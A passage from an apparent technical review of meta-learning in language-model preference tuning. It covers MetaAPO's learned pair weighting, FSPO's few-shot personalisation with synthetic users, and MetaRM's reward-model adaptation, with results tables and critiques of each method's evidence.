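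The evolved map was chosen for its performance on MBPP, but its small lead there did not carry over to HumanEval, a closely related task and the only test of transfer. On HumanEval, both neural maps did worse than the ordinary KL penalty.

It isn't clear that the shape of the penalty explains the gains on GSM8K. The neural maps' penalty had a weight of 0.0001, against 0.01 for the KL penalty. These weights aren't directly comparable because the penalties are on different scales, but the new penalties may have restrained the model less. Answers on GSM8K were 271 tokens long with the KL penalty, 431 with the random map and 442 with the evolved one, as one might expect if the model had more freedom to write out its reasoning. A run with a weaker KL penalty, or with none, could settle the question, but the main comparison doesn't include one.

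Yuan and colleagues see steadier results as the main benefit of evolution, because the spread between runs on MBPP fell from 0.6 points to 0.2. If the two maps were equally steady, a drop at least that large would still happen about one time in ten with three runs of each.

The search was also weak. Twelve candidates give a very noisy estimate of the best direction among 380 parameters, and the team had to reject any step that didn't improve the average score. The search on the ant trained more than 360 times as many agents, so the 2026 result doesn't show whether a longer search would find a better map. Because each run involved training a language model, even the 180 runs used far more compute than a gain of a fraction of a point justified.

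## What else can be meta-learned besides the loss?

Searching for a loss takes from dozens to tens of thousands of training runs. Some researchers instead keep an ordinary loss and meta-learn another part of preference tuning, usually within a single run. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling*, learn how much weight to give each training pair. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *FSPO*, train a model to infer a person's preferences from a few examples. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MetaRM*, try to keep a reward model useful as the policy changes.

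These methods aim at different kinds of generalisation. New requests change the distribution of prompts (prompt shift), and the usual test is whether the answers suit people in general. A new person may send a familiar prompt but want a different answer. A changing policy changes the distribution of responses (response shift), even on prompts that the reward model was trained on. Success at one kind of generalisation is weak evidence of success at the others.

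| Method | What it learns | Learning signal | What is new in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaAPO | A weight for each training pair | Whether the policy fits the old pair or a new one better | Ordinary chat prompts |
| FSPO | To infer a user's taste from examples | Loss on another pair from the same user | Users and questions |
| MetaRM | A reward model | The original pairs, plus the spread of scores on the policy's current answers | The policy's answers and, in one test, the prompts |

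### Learning where to generate new answers

MetaAPO (meta-weighted adaptive preference optimisation) starts from a fixed set of pairs and generates new answers for only some of the prompts. For each pair it computes a score, $\ell = \log\sigma(\beta\rho)$, which is the DPO loss with its sign reversed. The score is near zero when the policy strongly favours the answer labelled as better, and very negative when it ranks the pair the wrong way round. A small network with 100 hidden units turns this score into a weight $w$ between 0 and 1.

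With probability $1-w$, the current policy writes eight answers to the prompt, and a reward model picks the best and worst to form a new pair. The policy then trains on both pairs by minimising

$$-\big[\,w\,\ell_{\mathrm{old}} + (1-w)\,\ell_{\mathrm{new}}\,\big]$$

A pair with a weight of 0.3 therefore has a 70% chance of getting new answers, and if it does, the new pair makes up 70% of the weight for that prompt. Prompts that get no new answers drop out of that round of training.

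The policy and the weighting network learn in turn. After every eight policy updates, the policy stays fixed while the network learns from the pairs used since its last update. If $h_\phi$ is the network, the gradient of its loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell_{\mathrm{new}} - \ell_{\mathrm{old}})\,\nabla_\phi h_\phi(\ell_{\mathrm{old}})\big]$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, the old pair has a margin of −10, and the new pair has a margin of 5. Their scores are −1.31 and −0.47, so the update lowers the weight of old pairs with scores near −1.31.

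This is a looser kind of meta-learning than the search for DiscoPOP, in which the outer loop scored each trained policy on a benchmark. Here the network minimises the same loss as the policy, which does not measure whether the policy will write better answers. Because the loss is linear in $w$, minimising it puts all the weight on whichever pair the policy already fits better on average. A high score on the new pair means that the policy already ranks its own answers as the reward model does, not that it has much left to learn from them, although Yang and colleagues call the difference between the two scores a potential gain. The case for the method therefore depends on its results.

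MetaAPO also generates and labels answers during training, so it is not purely offline. In the main experiments, the reward model learned from the same UltraFeedback pairs as the policy, so the new labels added no new outside judgements. The policy first went through a pass of ordinary DPO on those pairs. Without this pass, every margin would be zero and the network could not tell the pairs apart.

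### Does the learned weighting help?

The table gives length-controlled win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2, raw win rates (%) on Arena-Hard and scores on MT-Bench, all judged by GPT-4o.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench | Qwen2.5-7B: AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 17.3 | 18.5 | 6.63 | 34.1 | 48.5 | 7.71 |
| Offline DPO | 25.2 | 28.9 | 6.94 | 36.8 | 49.0 | 7.83 |
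| Offline SimPO | 38.2 | 37.8 | 7.51 | 40.8 | 54.6 | 7.58 |
| Online DPO | 40.0 | 38.0 | 7.33 | 46.6 | 53.7 | 7.51 |
| PPO | 40.5 | 40.8 | 7.35 | 44.3 | 55.1 | 7.65 |
| MetaAPO | 43.2 | 43.9 | 7.56 | 47.7 | 58.4 | 7.78 |

MetaAPO came first in every column except the last, where offline DPO did slightly better. On AlpacaEval 2, it beat the next best method by 2.7 points with Llama and 1.0 with Qwen, though the Qwen lead could easily be due to chance. SimPO achieved about four fifths of MetaAPO's gain on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama, without generating any new answers.

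MetaAPO's reduction in computing is clearer. It generated new answers for 58% of the prompts and took 186 minutes on eight H100 processors, compared with 395 for online DPO and 936 for PPO.

Yang's team also replaced parts of the method with simpler rules, using the Llama model.

| Version | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | Prompts with new answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 43.2 | 43.9 | 58 |
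| New answers for a random half | 38.5 | 37.3 | 50 |
| New answers below a fixed score | 42.9 | 40.7 | 53 |
| New answers for every prompt | 42.0 | 40.2 | 100 |
| Old and new pairs count equally | 37.7 | 39.2 | 67 |
| Network copied from a finished run, then frozen | 40.0 | 39.9 | 61 |
| Fixed formula instead of a network | 40.5 | 38.3 | 61 |

Choosing prompts by a fixed threshold did almost as well as the learned rule on AlpacaEval 2, but not on Arena-Hard. The weight given to each pair seems to matter more, since weighting all pairs equally lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 5.5 points and left the model behind ordinary online DPO. Learning the weights instead of setting them by a formula added 2.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 5.6 on Arena-Hard.

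Changing the labeller made a bigger difference than any of this. With a public reward model trained on other preference data as the labeller, MetaAPO's length-controlled win rate with Llama rose from 43.2% to 50.4%. PPO's rose from 40.5% to 49.0%, which cut MetaAPO's lead to 1.4 points.

The 7,000-pair Argilla set is closer in size to the small datasets that many developers have. With this set, MetaAPO reached 27.3%, against 25.9% for the next best method and 17.3% for the SFT model. Its lead and its gain over SFT were both much smaller than with UltraFeedback's 64,000 pairs.

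These results are for ordinary new requests, with answers scored by a general judge. On other skills, MetaAPO raised Llama's accuracy on school mathematics from 72.7% to 77.2% but lowered its IFEval score from 71.0 to 68.2. Online DPO lowered the IFEval score further, to 63.4, so the old pairs may have helped to preserve precise instruction-following. None of the tests varied who was making the request.

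### Learning to read a person's preferences

Most preference datasets pool the judgements of many people. If half of those people like brief answers and half like long ones, a model trained on the pool cannot satisfy both groups. Few-shot preference optimisation (FSPO) records who made each judgement and treats each person as a separate task.

In each training step, the model receives a few of one user's preference pairs as part of its prompt. It then trains with a DPO or IPO loss on another pair from the same user:

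$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{user}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_\theta(\text{held-out pair} \mid \text{a few other pairs from that user})\big]$$

Suppose a user's examples favour a quiet dinner over a party on a yacht. If the held-out question is about a new hobby, the model should learn to make photography more likely than nightclubs. In the inner loop, the model only reads the examples, so its weights don't change for a new user. The outer loop is ordinary training across many users.

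Eight binary preferences can distinguish at most $2^8 = 256$ kinds of user, and fewer if some of the preferences can be predicted from others.

In an optional step, the model writes a short description of the user before it answers. The true description is known for synthetic users, so Singh and colleagues could also train this step with preference pairs, marking the description closer to the true one as chosen.

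### Why the synthetic data had to be varied and consistent

Collecting many judgements from each of thousands of people would be expensive, so Singh's team generated more than a million preferences with language models. The preferences covered three tasks: reviews of films and books, explanations for readers with different levels of education, and general questions from 1,500 invented people who differed in age, sex and location.

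The examples are useful in training only if they help to predict the held-out choice. The model could learn to ignore them if all users wanted the same thing, since it could learn the common taste instead, or if each user's choices were random. The data therefore needs users who differ from one another but are each consistent in their choices.

To vary the answers, the team had a model list several viewpoints on a question, then had several models write an answer from each viewpoint. For a question about learning to cook, one answer might recommend online videos and another a cooking class. Answers to the same question had an average semantic similarity of 0.94 with ordinary sampling from one model and 0.71 with this method.

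Consistency was harder, because short descriptions leave many preferences unspecified. A user whose description omits diet might prefer vegan cakes in one pair and a steakhouse in the next. When a description did not settle a choice, the team had a language model pick an answer at random and add a detail to the description that would produce the same choice in future. They then relabelled the pairs using the fuller descriptions. They also discarded labels that changed when the two answers were swapped. When users disagreed too much, they regenerated the data so that lessons from one user could still apply to another.

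After this refinement, label uncertainty fell from 0.64 to 0.13 nats, roughly the difference between a judge who picks the same answer 66% of the time and one who does so 97% of the time. These measurements show that the data became more varied and consistent, but not how much each step added to the final win rates.

### From invented users to real ones

The base model was Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. In the general-question task, both the users and the questions were new. A language model that could see each user's description compared the tuned model's answers with the untuned model's.

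| Method | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Untuned model, given the user's examples | 63.2 |
| SFT with the user's examples | 62.8 |
| IPO | 72.4 |
| FSPO with IPO | 82.6 |
| FSPO with IPO, writing a description first | 90.3 |
| Untuned model, given the true description | 90.9 |

The model trained with plain IPO apparently received no examples from the user, yet it beat the untuned model 72.4% of the time. More than two thirds of FSPO's margin above a 50% win rate may therefore come from preference tuning in general, and the remaining ten points or so from adapting to the user.

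The last two rows are nearly equal, so writing a description worked almost as well as giving the untuned model the true one. A developer might get a similar benefit by asking people to describe themselves, although real people may leave out what matters. The judging procedure resembled the one that produced the training labels, which probably favours FSPO.

On the review task, FSPO with eight examples won 80.4% of comparisons for the kinds of user seen in training and 73.6% for new, "interpolated" users, who presumably combined tastes that the model had seen separately. It therefore adapted less well to new users even on this simple task, where users differed only in how positive and how brief they liked reviews to be.

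The study of real people had 50 participants from several continents. They first chose between pairs of answers, and these choices became the examples. They then compared answers to 11 new questions without knowing which model had written them. They preferred FSPO's answer to the untuned model's 68.2% of the time, and to an SFT model's 72.3% of the time.

This is good evidence that training on invented users can help with real ones, which a test with a simulated judge could not have shown. The reported significance test treats every judgement as independent, although the same people and questions recur, so its tiny p-value overstates the certainty. More seriously, the participants did not compare FSPO with a preference-tuned model that lacked their examples, so some of them may just have liked the better-tuned answers.

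The results are stronger evidence of generalisation to new users than to new kinds of request. The held-out questions were new, but they resembled the training questions and mostly concerned recommendations such as travel. Learning users' travel preferences may not improve a model's answers to unrelated requests, such as questions about tenancy law. The team left political and moral preferences out of this study and warns that adapting to them could reinforce a user's biases.

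### A reward model for a changing policy

Dou's team noticed that a reward model gives increasingly similar scores to a policy's answers as reinforcement learning proceeds, which leaves the policy little to learn from. New human labels for the latest answers would help, but MetaRM uses only the old labelled pairs and new unlabelled answers.

For $k$ answers to the same prompt from the current policy, with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_k$, it first measures how far apart the rewards are:

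$$J = \frac{2}{k^2}\sum_{i<j}\sigma\big(|r_i - r_j|\big)$$

Each step of reward-model training then has two parts. The first makes a temporary copy of the weights and moves it in the direction that increases the spread. The second calculates the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss $\mathcal{L}$ on labelled pairs using the copy, and applies the resulting gradient to the original weights:

$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\,\nabla J(\theta), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta')$$

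Dou and colleagues say that this puts more weight on labelled pairs that also help to separate the new answers. The update rule seems to do something closer to the opposite. As in DPO, a pair has less weight in the gradient when the chosen answer has a larger lead in reward. If the temporary step widens a lead from 1 to 1.5, the weight falls from 0.27 to 0.18, and if the step narrows the lead to 0.5, the weight rises to 0.38. Unless changes elsewhere in the network outweigh this, training concentrates on the pairs where spreading the scores works against the label. That could still be useful, because it discourages the model from separating answers in ways that contradict the labels.

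However, $J$ increases whenever two scores move apart, even if the worse answer gets the higher score, so a larger $J$ does not mean that the answers are ranked more accurately. In the team's tests, MetaRM kept its accuracy on held-out pairs from the original data and gave more varied scores to the new answers. Neither result shows that it ranked the new answers correctly, so the best evidence of that is the quality of the policies trained with it.

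The main experiments alternated between updating the reward model and training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with PPO. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the policy's answer to the SFT model's. The remaining comparisons include ties, which were common in the two dialogue tasks.

| Task | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
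| Harmless dialogue | 44 | 65 | 69 | 64 | not reported |
| Helpful dialogue | 39 | 62 | 73 | 67 | not reported |
| Summaries | 51 | 55 | 67 | 78 | 72 |

The policies improved for three or four rounds without new labels, then got worse. Each win rate comes from only 100 prompts, so any single drop could be chance, but human judges also found a decline in the last round of all three tasks. In the dialogue experiments, the reward kept rising in the fourth round while the answers got worse. MetaRM therefore seems to delay over-optimisation rather than prevent it, and developers still need outside judgements to know when to stop.

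MetaRM's best policies also beat plain PPO, by 65% to 5% on helpful dialogue and 62% to 31% on summaries. But the team chose the best round using the same kind of win rate, and the comparison appears to be between several rounds of MetaRM training and one round of PPO. A fairer baseline would have been PPO repeated for the same number of rounds with an ordinary reward model.

Dou and colleagues also tested MetaRM on prompts from datasets other than the one that supplied the dialogue preferences in the main experiments, and report that it again beat SFT and plain PPO. This is the closest MetaRM comes to a test on new requests, but it adapts the reward model using answers to prompts from the new source, so a developer would need a sample of the new requests beforehand.

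### Later attempts to keep the reward current

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, address the same problem without meta-learning. They periodically retrain the reward model on the old pairs, giving each pair the weight

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

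Pairs of answers that the current policy is likely to write therefore get more weight. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, the runaway policy gives them probabilities of 0.09, 0.01 and 0.90. A pair comparing A with B gets a weight of 0.006, and one comparing A with C gets a weight of 1.01, about 180 times as much. The reward model is then trained mainly to judge how good C is, which matters most for this policy. As with KLDPO, though, reweighting cannot help if no pair includes C.

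Unlike MetaRM's spread, this correction has a clear statistical justification. As the number of pairs grows, the reward model approaches the best one available for the current policy's answers. An uncorrected model may not, because it cannot match human preferences everywhere and will fit the reference model's answers instead. However, the correction's weights can become enormous. If both answers in a pair have gained 5 in log-probability, the pair's weight is about 22,000, and a few such pairs could dominate training. Raising the weights to a power below 1 makes training steadier but the correction less exact. Ackermann and colleagues report better results than PPO and DPO on summaries and chat.

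*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a newer method that is also called MetaRM but is unrelated to Dou's. It scores the written critiques that another reward model produces. Before each round of scoring, it is updated on critiques from one part of the dataset to keep up with changes in how the other model writes.

Chu (2026) makes the largest claim, in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The method learns a term that is added to the reward from 64 auxiliary tasks, then freezes it and uses it in reinforcement learning. Chu reports a length-controlled win rate of 90.8% on AlpacaEval 2, against 84.3% for GRPO alone. But Chu also reports 61.0% for Llama-3-8B before any of this tuning, whereas Kim, Lee and colleagues measured 24.2% for the instruction-tuned version even after some DPO. Scores this far from other published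 ones need an independent check.

Chu's argument that the addition cannot change which policy is best also has a problem. Over a whole answer, the addition depends only on the starting and final states, but the final state includes the answer, which the policy chooses. If the addition varies between answers to the same prompt, it can change which one is best. If it doesn't, it cancels when GRPO compares them and has no effect on training.
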